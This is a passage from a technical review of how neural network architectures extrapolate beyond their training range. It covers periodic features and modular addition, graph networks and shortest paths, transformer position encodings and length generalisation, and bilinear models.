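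Their test with a random lookup table is more convincing. Each position in a cycle of up to 512 steps had one of 256 arbitrary labels, so the features supplied the period but not the labels. Three sequence architectures, including a transformer, trained on four cycles and then labelled two more. With features of exactly the right period, their error rates were at most 0.2%. With standard position encodings, which the next section explains, their error rates were at least 96%, close to guessing.

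Fourier features work because they map inputs onto a circle, which is bounded, so every test input falls where training inputs have already fallen. Other correct transformations lack this advantage. Taking logarithms, for example, turns Kepler's third law into a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on data from 1,881 exoplanets close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of 481 more distant ones. An ordinary network had an error of 79.0% on the raw numbers and still had an error of 60.9% on the logarithms, because the logarithms of the larger orbits also lay outside the training range. Linear regression on the same logarithms had an error of 3.8%.

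### Addition on a clock

Modular addition means adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves 2. The task suits sine units because it is the same as turning the hand of a clock with seven marks. Each number s has the angle 2πs/7, so one step is about 51.4 degrees, 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. These add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2.

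Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, turn the clock into a network with two hidden units. The input is a list of counts, one for each number from 0 to p − 1, recording how often that number occurs in the sum. Both units multiply each count by the number's angle and so compute the total angle θ. One unit outputs sin θ. The other has a bias of π/2 and outputs sin(θ + π/2), which equals cos θ. The score for each candidate answer q is then

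sin(2πq/p) sin θ + cos(2πq/p) cos θ = cos(θ − 2πq/p),

and the network picks the answer with the highest score. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the score is 1 for the answer 2, about 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6. A longer sum only turns the hand further, so the same two units are exact for any number of terms. (Without the bias, Huang and Li's construction for all lengths needs (p − 1)/2 units when p is odd, and it fails when the remainder is 0, because all the sines are then zero and every answer ties.)

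ReLU networks need more units as the sums get longer. Take a sum of m zeros and change the zeros to ones, one at a time. With p = 7, the correct answer runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6, then starts again at 0, so a different answer must have the top score after every change. Along this path each ReLU unit bends at most once, so the scores of a network with d units consist of at most d + 1 straight pieces. On one straight piece, the score for 4 can overtake the score for 3 only once, and the same holds for each of the p pairs of neighbouring answers. That allows at most p(d + 1) changes of leader, plus two more for each bend. Hence m ≤ 2d + p(d + 1), or

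d ≥ (m − p)/(p + 2).

With p = 7 and 100 terms, the network needs at least 11 units.

Huang and Li also prove that a ReLU network without biases cannot be exact at two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. In such a network, multiplying all the counts by a positive constant multiplies all the scores by the same constant, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The network therefore gives the same answer to 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1, although the correct answers with p = 7 are 2 and 3.

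This proof fails for networks with biases, which ReLU networks normally have. Biases can let a network fit several lengths, but Ziyin and colleagues' theorem implies that its scores eventually become linear as more ones are added. From some point on, the same answer always scores highest. Therefore, no ReLU network of fixed size that works from these counts can be exact at every length.

Huang and Li trained networks of 1,024 units on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 terms, with p = 53 or 97, and tested them on up to 811 terms. Once the training set contained about 8,000 examples, the sine networks were perfect at the training lengths and almost perfect at far greater ones. Accuracy on such long sums requires very precise angles. In the two-unit network with p = 97, if every number's angle had the same error, a sum of 811 terms would multiply that error by 811, so the answer would be correct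 only if the error in each angle was below about 0.0023 degrees. The ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and fell to chance (about 1% for p = 97) on long sums.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Huang and Li tried seven strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and reported the best accuracy at each test length, so an engineer without long sums to test on might do worse. Adding a bias made the sine networks less sensitive to the strength of weight decay. Second, neither kind of network had biases in the direct comparison, which handicaps ReLU more. The lack of biases is a likelier reason for the ReLU networks' collapse than the width bound, which requires only eight units for 811 terms and p = 97. Without biases, a ReLU network's prediction depends only on the proportions of the numbers in a sum, and changing one term out of 811 hardly alters those proportions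 even though it changes the correct answer.

Huang and Li also put sine units into a one-layer transformer and trained it on 4,000 to 24,000 sums with p = 97. It reached high test accuracy with far fewer examples than the same transformer with ReLU or GELU (a smoothed ReLU). All training and test sums had three terms, so the experiment measures data efficiency but doesn't test generalisation to new lengths.

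### Ordinary networks that discover the clock

Networks without sine units can learn the same method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm inside small transformers trained on modular addition. The transformers had learned to convert addition into rotation around a circle. The transformers had also shown grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The researchers found that this change is less sudden than it looks, because the rotation mechanism grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, which fade afterwards.

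Later work found similar solutions in other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also use a small number of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm for transformers and multilayer networks, which had seemed to work differently.

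Multiplication gives the best example of a network finding a structure that people had missed. Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm only looked messier because the network was analysed with the wrong transform. The transformer it examines turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 equal to 3⁵ and 4 equal to 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, one adds the exponents on a clock with six marks, where 5 + 4 = 3. The result is 3³ = 27, which leaves 6 when divided by 7, as does 5 × 4 = 20. Building in the ordinary seven-mark clock would have been a mistake, because the exponents repeat every six steps.

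Researchers still disagree on how much of this needs explaining. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit adopts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory assumes the Fourier description. Fourier features can represent modular addition, but this does not imply that training must find them, so the paper tries to derive them from the training data and the largest terms in the gradient.

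A network that uses the clock algorithm for sums of the length it was trained on may not be able to use it for longer ones. The usual experiment trains a network on some of the p² possible pairs of numbers and tests it on the rest. Each number has occurred in training, so this tests unseen combinations rather than longer sums. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to sums of two to five terms and again finds Fourier features, but it trains a separate network for each number of terms.

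Transformers may struggle with sums longer than those in training. A transformer stores a separate vector for each token, so it can place all p numbers on a circle without computing a periodic function outside the training range. But to add two angles α and β, it needs products such as cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Ordinary layers may approximate these well only for the values that occur in training, and longer sums can produce other values. In the closest direct test, Huang and Li's ReLU networks failed, but they had only two layers and no biases, so the result doesn't settle whether transformers would fail too.

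### Finding the frequency

Modular addition is relatively easy for sine units to learn because many frequencies are correct. When p is prime, the angles 2πks/p work for every whole number k from 1 to p − 1. A wave measured over time usually has only one correct frequency, and gradient descent, the standard training method, has great difficulty finding it.

Suppose the target is sin(x) over ten full cycles and the model is sin(wx), with only w to learn. Writing L for the length of the record (here 20π), the mean squared error is approximately

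1 − sin((w − 1)L) / ((w − 1)L).

The error is zero at w = 1 and close to 1 almost everywhere else, with small ripples. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it finds the right frequency only if it starts within about 7% of that value. If it starts at w = 1.13, it settles in a local minimum near 1.12, where the error is still 0.87. A longer record allows a more precise frequency estimate but also narrows the valley around the right value, so more data can make the search harder. *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2022) describes the same error surface, with its many local minima, and replaces the sine during training with a complex exponential that gives more useful gradients.

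The problem gets worse in high dimensions. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) shows that for a fast-varying periodic target, the gradient hardly depends on which target is the true one, so training follows nearly the same path for all of them. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network cannot learn certain periodic functions of d inputs in a number of steps polynomial in d. This holds even when every unit in the network has the same form as the target, so building in the right kind of unit is not always enough.

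In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found the same difficulty with Snake. In their simplest test, a single Snake unit had to learn a Snake signal with a = 1, starting from a random value of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs stopped at a nearby local minimum, and only a small minority recovered a = 1. In networks with 128 Snake units, training often raised the frequency. The ripple in x + sin²(ax)/a shrinks as a grows, so the units became almost straight lines, and the network joined up the training points much as an ordinary one would. Belcak and Wattenhofer followed Ziyin and colleagues' set-up, but they concluded that Snake consistently fails at periodic extrapolation, whether a is fixed or learned.

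Recurrent networks that predict each value from the preceding ones did better in Belcak and Wattenhofer's tests, although their predictions gradually drifted from the wave's frequency, height or shape. The best results came from training a population of networks, each assigned its own candidate period. A network with candidate period T received the remainder of x after division by T, and the search generated new candidates from the most successful ones. This method builds in periodicity and finds the period without gradient descent, but someone must supply a range of plausible periods.

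A good fit to the training data does not show that the frequency is right. On an artificial periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues compared Fourier features of the exact frequency with features whose frequency was 10% too low. The wrong features gave a slightly smaller error inside the training range (0.004 against 0.008) but about 30 times the error outside it (0.258 against 0.008). Within a single cycle, features with a slightly low frequency still give each input a distinct encoding, so a flexible network can use them to fit the data. Without Fourier features, the error outside the range rose to 0.554. In the lookup-table experiment, training encodings with learnable frequencies did not reliably recover the period, although the encodings could represent it exactly.

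An extreme version of this problem appears in learning theory. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every possible pattern of answers. Huang and Li cite a classical result that the signs of sin(ax) on the whole numbers have infinite VC dimension, even though a is the only adjustable number. Take the inputs 2, 4, 8 and so on, and write a/π as a binary fraction. Each doubling moves the next digit to just left of the binary point, and that digit decides the sign. For the pattern plus, minus, plus, a = 5π/16 gives sin(5π/8) > 0, sin(5π/4) < 0 and sin(5π/2) > 0. The digits after the first three can be anything, so matching these three signs doesn't determine the sign at 16.

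Huang and Li avoid this by bounding the length of the sums. A sine network of fixed width then needs a number of examples roughly proportional to p, which is close to the minimum for standard training methods. This guarantee covers only new sums of the same length as those in training. For longer sums, they prove that a correct network exists and show experiments in which training found good ones, but they don't prove that training must find one.

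Engineers can catch some wrong choices of input features by holding out data at the edge of the training range. Aguilar and colleagues generated 300 datasets from a sine wave and chose between Fourier features, two sets of polynomial features and the raw input. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random points from inside the range, selected the Fourier features 81.3% of the time. Holding out a strip just beyond the range selected them every time.

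Netanyahu and colleagues found that their ordinary networks failed to extrapolate in most settings even with periodic activations. They took these activations from earlier work on Fourier features, which engineers mostly use to help networks fit fine detail rather than to match a particular period. The result is therefore evidence against adding sines and hoping that training will find the right frequencies, but not against using features with the correct period. Their own bilinear method extrapolated the periodic functions without being given the period, and it also handles waves that grow in size, which exact periodicity rules out.

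### Newer designs

The Fourier Analysis Network, or FAN, mixes periodic and ordinary units in every layer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FAN*, define a layer as

[cos(Wx), sin(Wx), σ(Vx + b)],

where σ is an ordinary activation such as GELU, and W, V and b are learned. By default, a quarter of the outputs are cosines, a quarter are sines and half are ordinary. In their plots, FAN continued several periodic functions well beyond the training range, while multilayer networks and transformers did not. Dong and colleagues also found Snake limited outside the range. When they put FAN layers into a transformer for forecasting weather, traffic and similar series, the average squared error fell from 0.994 to 0.839.

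*How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (Jeong and Kim, 2025) tested whether such gains come from periodicity. Networks had to distinguish noisy sine waves from pure noise. After six passes through the training data, replacing some ReLU units with sines raised accuracy from 73.4% to 80.9%, while replacing them with cosines lowered it from 76.0% to 68.0%. Two non-repeating functions worked as well as the full sine: tanh, and a sine that stays flat after a quarter-cycle in each direction. Jeong and Kim conclude that the benefit comes from the sine's slope near zero, which keeps units learning when ReLU units would get stuck at zero. After 60 passes, the advantage had nearly vanished (86.4% against 85.8%).

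Jeong and Kim tested classification, so their results don't contradict FAN's success at continuing waves. But their results do mean that better scores on language or images aren't reliable evidence that FAN has found hidden cycles in that data.

Another design changes the input encoding. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) rescales each number to between 0 and 1 and gives it to ordinary multilayer networks as binary digits. The networks can then extrapolate sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves. Binary digits are themselves periodic. The second digit after the point, for example, changes each time x increases by 0.25. This may explain why training must extend beyond 0.5, where the first digit becomes 1, why predictions are valid only up to 1, and why they are most accurate when the whole range contains an even number of cycles.

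A single built-in period T does not help when each example has its own period. Zheng and Layton (2026), in *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, studied models of biological oscillators whose settings determine both the period and the shape of the cycle. Networks that predicted the oscillation over a fixed stretch of time did well for periods like those in training. When they were trained only on shorter periods and tested on longer ones, the error rose to 0.228 for one oscillator and 0.200 for another, on a scale where the training data have variance 1. The reason is again that small differences in frequency accumulate. Oscillations that differ by 0.01 cycles per hour are a full cycle apart after 100 hours.

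Zheng and Layton address this by measuring the period of each training example and teaching the network the period and the shape of a single cycle separately. Stretching every cycle to the same length reduced the errors to 0.0104 and 0.0163. The network learns the period as an ordinary number, so training doesn't have to find a frequency inside a sine function. But these lower errors measure only the shape of the cycle. To predict the oscillation on the original time scale, the network must also extrapolate the period, and any error in the period accumulates over successive cycles.

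## The case for transformers and graph networks

A designer can build in a rotation group or a period only if they know it. Often they know only that the input consists of separate things that affect one another and follow the same laws. Defenders of graph networks and transformers think this is enough structure to build in. Battaglia and colleagues describe a designer who provides entities (such as balls or words) and the relations between them, and a network that learns rules it applies to every entity and every relation. They expect this to produce combinatorial generalisation, because a rule learned from some pairs of entities also applies to new pairs and to larger arrangements.

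### The graph network block

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Battaglia and colleagues' design, each node i has a list of numbers v(i). Each edge k runs from a sender node s to a receiver node r and has its own list e(k). The graph as a whole also has a list, u.

Their running example is a set of balls connected by springs. Suppose balls A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, with no gravity. One spring joins A to B and another joins B to C. Both have a natural length of 1 and pull with a force of 2 for each unit of stretch. Each spring becomes two edges, one in each direction. The block then makes three updates:

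1. The edge update is e′(k) = φᵉ(e(k), v(r), v(s), u). A learned function φᵉ computes a new value for each edge from its old value, the nodes at its two ends and u. Here it could compute the force on the receiver. The spring between A and B is not stretched, so its force is 0. The other is stretched by 1, so it pulls B with a force of +2 and C with a force of −2.
2. The node update is v′(i) = φᵛ(ē(i), v(i), u), where ē(i) combines the new values of all edges that arrive at node i. If the block adds them, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 2 and −2, and φᵛ can turn these into new velocities and positions.
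3. The global update is u′ = φᵘ(ē, v̄, u), where ē and v̄ combine the new values of all edges and all nodes. It could compute the total energy of the system.

The three functions are usually small multilayer networks. The block uses the same φᵉ for every edge and the same φᵛ for every node. The combining step, such as a sum, mean or maximum, must accept any number of inputs and ignore their order. A block trained on three balls can therefore process 300. In one block, a ball receives information only from its direct neighbours, but after two blocks A's state also depends on C.

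### Self-attention as message passing

Self-attention is a block of this kind on a complete graph, where every node sends a message to every node, including itself. From its own numbers, each item i computes a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value z(i). The message from item j to item i has two parts, the weight exp(q(i)·k(j)) and the value z(j) multiplied by that weight. Item i adds up both parts separately and divides one total by the other:

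Σⱼ exp(q(i)·k(j)) z(j) / Σⱼ exp(q(i)·k(j)).

This is the weighted average from the first section (designers also scale the scores by a constant). The small network that follows is the node update. A graph network receives the relations as part of its input, whereas a transformer has to learn from data which items are relevant to each other.

This shows why both designs have the reordering symmetry mentioned in the first section, called permutation equivariance. If we renumber the nodes and their edges, each node still receives the same messages, and their sum does not depend on the order, so the node's output is the same as before, under its new number. Even five planets can be listed in 120 orders, and Battaglia and colleagues point out that an ordinary multilayer network might in the worst case have to learn each order separately.

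Designers can also put structure into the graph instead of the architecture. Jiang and colleagues turned the screens of simple grid games into graphs and labelled each edge with the direction between two neighbouring cells. With one weight matrix for each label, the graph network computes an ordinary 3×3 convolution, up to a scaling constant. They then added labels for relations that a small filter cannot capture, such as "anywhere to the left" and "in the same row or column". The game-playing agents generalised better than convolutional ones, including on maps with a different number of lava rivers than the training maps. But the labels were still chosen by people who knew which spatial relations mattered.

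### Shortest paths on three nodes

A graph network can process larger graphs than it saw in training, but its answers may be wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proposed a condition for success. ReLU networks cannot continue a wave because their outputs become straight lines far from the data, which in their experiments happened almost immediately outside the training range. The same behaviour is an advantage when the target is linear. They proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear target exactly, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. They hypothesised that a network extrapolates well when the nonlinear steps of an algorithm are built into its architecture or input features, so that it has only linear steps to learn. They called this linear algorithmic alignment.

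Finding shortest paths is their main example. Take a source node s and two other nodes, a and b, with edges of length 2 between s and a, 3 between a and b, and 7 between s and b. The Bellman–Ford algorithm stores the shortest distance found so far, d(v), for each node v. It starts with d(s) = 0 and a very large number for the other nodes, and then repeats the update

d(v) = min over u of d(u) + w(u, v),

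where w(u, v) is the length of the edge and u runs over v's neighbours and v itself, at distance 0. After one round, d(a) = 2 and d(b) = 7. In the second round, b has three candidates: 0 + 7 = 7 directly from s, 2 + 3 = 5 through a, and its own earlier value of 7. The minimum is 5, which is correct.

If a graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, its learned edge function only has to compute d(u) + w(u, v), which is linear with both coefficients equal to 1. A network that has learned this function also gives correct answers when the edges are a hundred times longer or a node has fifty neighbours.

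If the network adds its messages instead, an edge function that computes d(u) + w(u, v) gives b a total of 7 + 5 + 7 = 19. The node update cannot recover the minimum from this total, because candidates of 6, 6 and 7 also add up to 19 but have a minimum of 6. The learned functions therefore have to be nonlinear. For example, the edge function could compute e⁻ˣ for each candidate x, and the node update could take the negative logarithm of the sum. For 7, 5 and 7 this gives about 4.76, and steeper exponentials come closer to 5. A ReLU network can approximate these curves within the training range, so a network that adds can do well on graphs like those it was trained on. Outside that range the approximations become linear, and the node update again cannot recover the minimum from the total.

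Xu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this reasoning. Networks did well on graphs with new sizes, shapes and edge lengths when they took a minimum to find shortest paths, or a maximum to find the largest number of edges at any node, but not when they added instead. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those used in training.

The nonlinear step can also go into the input. To predict how a body moves under gravity, a network must compute the term m(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³ for each other body, where x is the first body's position and m and x′ are the other body's mass and position. When Xu and colleagues supplied this term as an edge feature, the network extrapolated better to new masses and distances, even though the term can be computed from the masses and positions it already received.

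These results support graph networks, but they weaken the idea that a general design needs only the entities and relations built in and can learn the rest. The minimum plays the same role here as the correct period did for waves, and the gravity feature is most of Newton's law. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinearity often takes expert knowledge or an extensive search over models.

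The training graphs also affected the errors. On the largest-degree task, errors were higher after training on cycles or ladders, where all graphs have the same largest or smallest number of edges per node. For shortest paths, training on very sparse or very dense graphs gave worse results than training on graphs in between.

### Larger graphs

A network with the right architecture could still fit small graphs by some method that fails on large ones. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that low training error rules this out in one case. Their simplest network takes a minimum and has five parameters. They train it to perform one Bellman–Ford update on eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges. If its error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, then its output on any graph differs from the correct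 value by at most ε times that value, plus ε. For example, a training error below 0.0005 guarantees an error of at most 1% of the correct value plus 0.01 on a graph of any size. The eight graphs are enough because each ReLU unit is either on or off, which leaves few possible functions, and the examples rule out the wrong ones.

Larger networks have more ways to fit the examples, so the theorem for them also requires a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. Bellman–Ford needs the fewest nonzero weights, and any network whose penalised error is close enough to the minimum must approximate it. In the experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights instead, which is easier to optimise. They trained a network to perform two updates at once, mostly on paths of at most five nodes, and tested it on random graphs. Running it three times in a row gives six updates. The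 table shows the average relative error in per cent.

| Nodes in the test graph | Two updates, no penalty | Two updates, penalty | Six updates, no penalty | Six updates, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

Graph size hardly affected the accuracy of a single pass, with or without the penalty. But long paths require running the network repeatedly, and without the penalty its errors accumulated from pass to pass.

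Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning, who train networks to carry out algorithms, usually measure progress on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms with training inputs of up to 16 items and test inputs of 64. Some methods also train on the algorithm's intermediate results, called hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average score of 96.64% for a network that stores information on pairs of nodes. The network updates the pair (i, k) by attending over every possible intermediate node j and combining the information stored on (i, j) and (j, k). Self-attention is the simpler case in which the network stores information on single nodes. FloydNet's design is still permutation-equivariant, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

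*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes three causes of attention becoming less accurate on larger inputs. The first is dilution. If the correct item's score exceeds every other score by 5, it receives at least 91% of the attention among 16 items, but its share can fall to 13% among 1,000, because each wrong item receives a little. The second is limited precision. With thousands of items, the gaps between scores can be smaller than the errors in the learned scores, even if those errors did no harm with 16 items. The third is drift, which affects networks that repeat the same step many times and carry slightly inaccurate numbers from one repetition to the next.

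Mohsenvand's layer, which also works on pairs, addresses all three. It keeps only the best candidates and the number of ties, compares counts inside the layer, and passes on only yes-or-no bits. In a test of finding the highest-priority item in a set, the layer trained on at most 16 items and was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. A network with the same internal comparisons but a soft count was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. Replacing its soft count with a hard one, without retraining, made it right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size, so the network had learned the correct comparisons and the soft count had caused the errors.

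On CLRS-30, a version that uses part of this recipe averaged 97.20% without hints when one network learned all thirty tasks. Choosing a setting for each task raised the average to 97.98%, though Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. Some of the remaining errors occur because string matching needs a count that the layer cannot store. Others occur because small training graphs rarely contain the cases that matter for finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another). Adding small graphs on which several saved models gave different answers raised the score on that task from 90.0% to 97.1%.

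*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that existing methods label most nodes correctly on shortest-path and spanning-tree tasks but often get at least one node in the graph wrong. If each node in a 64-node graph were independently correct 97% of the time, only about 14% of graphs would be entirely correct. The paper also reports that a method by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova solves several CLRS-30 problems with 100% correctness. That method uses discrete states and trains on the algorithm's true intermediate steps, known as hints. According to Mohsenvand, without hints it labels only 79% of nodes correctly on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node.

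Hints do not guarantee generalisation either. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a graph network that fits every hint in training but, on graphs outside the training range, still marks nodes as reached before the search has reached them.

### Telling a transformer where each word is

Full permutation equivariance is a disadvantage for sequences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Transformers therefore need information about order. Language models get some of this from a causal mask, which lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. Most designs also use a position encoding, and its form strongly affects length generalisation, the ability to handle correctly sequences longer than those in training.

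A learned absolute encoding adds a separate trained vector to the word at each position. If training sequences have at most 16 words, the vector for position 17 never affects the training error, so it stays random or shrinks to zero. A sinusoidal encoding uses sines and cosines of the position at fixed frequencies. It is defined at every length, but its frequencies may not match any cycle in the task.

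Rotary encoding, which many language models use, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in the plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the word's position. Write R(α) for a rotation by α, n for the query's position, t for the key's position and θ for the angle per step. The score is then

(R(nθ)q) · (R(tθ)k) = q · R((t − n)θ)k,

because rotating both vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged. Only the relative position t − n remains. With 30 degrees per step, a query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 by 90 degrees, a difference of 60 degrees. At positions 105 and 103 the difference is still 60 degrees. Rotary encoding thus builds in a symmetry of its own, since shifting both words by the same amount does not change their score.

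Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared rotary and learned absolute encodings on a simple task, copying the token just before the last one. They trained a single attention layer with each encoding on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and both versions were perfect at these lengths. At 48 tokens, the rotary version was still right 83% of the time. The absolute version fell to about 7% on all the longer sequences, close to the 5% expected from guessing, because it had learned to attend to a fixed position inside the training range instead of to the previous token.

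The rotary version always gave the most attention to the correct token, but the amount shrank as the number of tokens grew, which is the dilution that Mohsenvand measured. The shift symmetry also does not determine the scores for distances between tokens that never occurred in training. A sequence of 48 tokens contains pairs up to 47 steps apart, while pairs in the training sequences were at most 15 steps apart. The learned rule carries over only if none of these new distances happens to get a higher score than the correct one.

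ALiBi, another relative encoding, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the words. On Singh and colleagues' task it copied the previous token well (about 97% at 48 tokens) but failed when the target was two steps back (11–13%), because it always favours the nearest token. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) instead assign randomly sampled real numbers as positions during training, so that longer test sequences do not bring unfamiliar position values. They report better length generalisation and add the method to sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings.

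No position encoding is best for every task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers of three sizes with nine position encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. Sinusoidal encodings generalised when the task was to look up an item by its number. Relative encodings succeeded when the task was to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what came after it. Only a transformer without position encoding succeeded at checking brackets nested to any depth. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds that rotary encoding may impair length generalisation in practice, so the result on copying one token is not grounds for a general recommendation.

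### Which tasks carry over to longer sequences

The leading theory describes tasks by the programs that solve them. C-RASP is a small programming language whose main operation counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts, but not divide them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the language so that programs can also refer to nearby positions and to positions at regular intervals.

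A C-RASP program can decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros by counting each and comparing the counts. It can also decide whether brackets of one type are balanced, as in "(()())", by verifying that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. But no C-RASP program can decide whether the number of ones is even (parity).

Huang and colleagues prove that if a task has a program in the extended language, an idealised learner eventually generalises. For each n, the learner chooses a transformer that fits the task perfectly up to length n/2 and is nearly the simplest to do so, by a particular measure. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once n is large enough, only correct ones remain and the chosen transformer is right up to length n.

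They also show why this class can't copy arbitrary strings. These transformers can pass on only a summary of the first half of the input, and the size of that summary grows with the logarithm of the length. A summary that small can hold a count up to 1,000, which takes about ten bits, but not a string of 1,000 random bits. Copying becomes easy if no symbol repeats, because the transformer can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that follows it.

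Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, using lengths up to 50, and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They had already found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. The test slightly favoured the transformers, since the researchers chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100.

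Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on a wider set of tasks. C-RASP matched 13 of 16 outcomes on length generalisation, and the next best theory matched ten. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on brackets with limited nesting, where the transformers failed on longer strings. It also wrongly predicted failure at finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol, where 5 of 27 configurations succeeded up to length 256. This error arose partly because they used a version of C-RASP that lacks the operations on nearby positions. Their standard for success was also generous, because one successful training run was enough. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, one of five runs succeeded, in one of 27 configurations.

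C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers fail on parity, but its explanation, that no C-RASP program exists for the task, can be wrong. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could not even fit the training data for eight-bit strings, where their accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%. The obstacle there was training, since a large enough network can in principle store the answers for all 256 such strings.

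The theorem does not specify how long the training sequences must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know, but notes that it covers bounded versions of parity, on which transformers do not readily generalise. One explanation is that they would need an astronomically large sample to do so. The paper also cites a proof that no procedure can compute the required training length for every C-RASP program.

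Large language models can avoid some of these limits by writing out intermediate steps, a method the seven theories do not cover. Without such steps, none of the five pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested could reliably tell which of two symbols was more common in inputs of size 128, a task that small specialised transformers learned. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size but still failed at binary addition.

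Mohsenvand instead attached the pair-based layer to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The combined model was trained to determine whether one person was another's ancestor from up to 16 statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". When given 1,000 statements, it answered every question correctly, while the language model alone answered 44% correctly.

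## The case for bilinear models that predict from differences

Bilinear models restrict how two inputs can combine. If the restriction is tight enough, the combinations in the training data determine the missing ones, as in this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

If every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, the table has rank one, its second column is twice its first, and the missing entry must be 3 · 4 / 2 = 6. This assumption is still an inductive bias, since under the additive structure from the first section the answer would be 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

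A table has rank p if every entry is a sum of p such products and fewer products would not be enough. Each row then has a list of p numbers, each column has another, and an entry is the inner product of the two lists. Researchers call the task of filling in the gaps matrix completion. Early theory assumed that entries were missing at random, but in extrapolation a whole block is missing. Divide a large table into four blocks, with M₁₁ at the top left, M₁₂ at the top right, M₂₁ at the bottom left and the missing M₂₂ at the bottom right. If M₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table, then

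M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂,

where M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M₁₁. Multiplying by it corresponds to dividing by 2 in the small table.

The top-left block has to contain enough information to determine what is missing. If the small table could have rank two, any number would fit the gap. Any number would also fit at rank one if both entries in the top row were 0. A top-left entry close to zero makes the answer very sensitive to error. If it is 0.1, the missing entry is 120, but an error of 0.05 in the top-left entry changes the answer to 80 or 240. When the top-left entry is 2, the same error only moves the answer to between about 5.9 and 6.2.

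### Turning a missing range into a missing combination

Colours and shapes form a table naturally, but a single number such as x = 45 has no obvious parts. Netanyahu and colleagues create the parts by subtraction. Their method, bilinear transduction, writes an input x as a training point x′, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ = x − x′. It then predicts

h(x) = f(Δ) · g(x′),

where f and g are ordinary networks that each output a list of p numbers. If the task has several outputs, each has its own f and g. The method works as follows:

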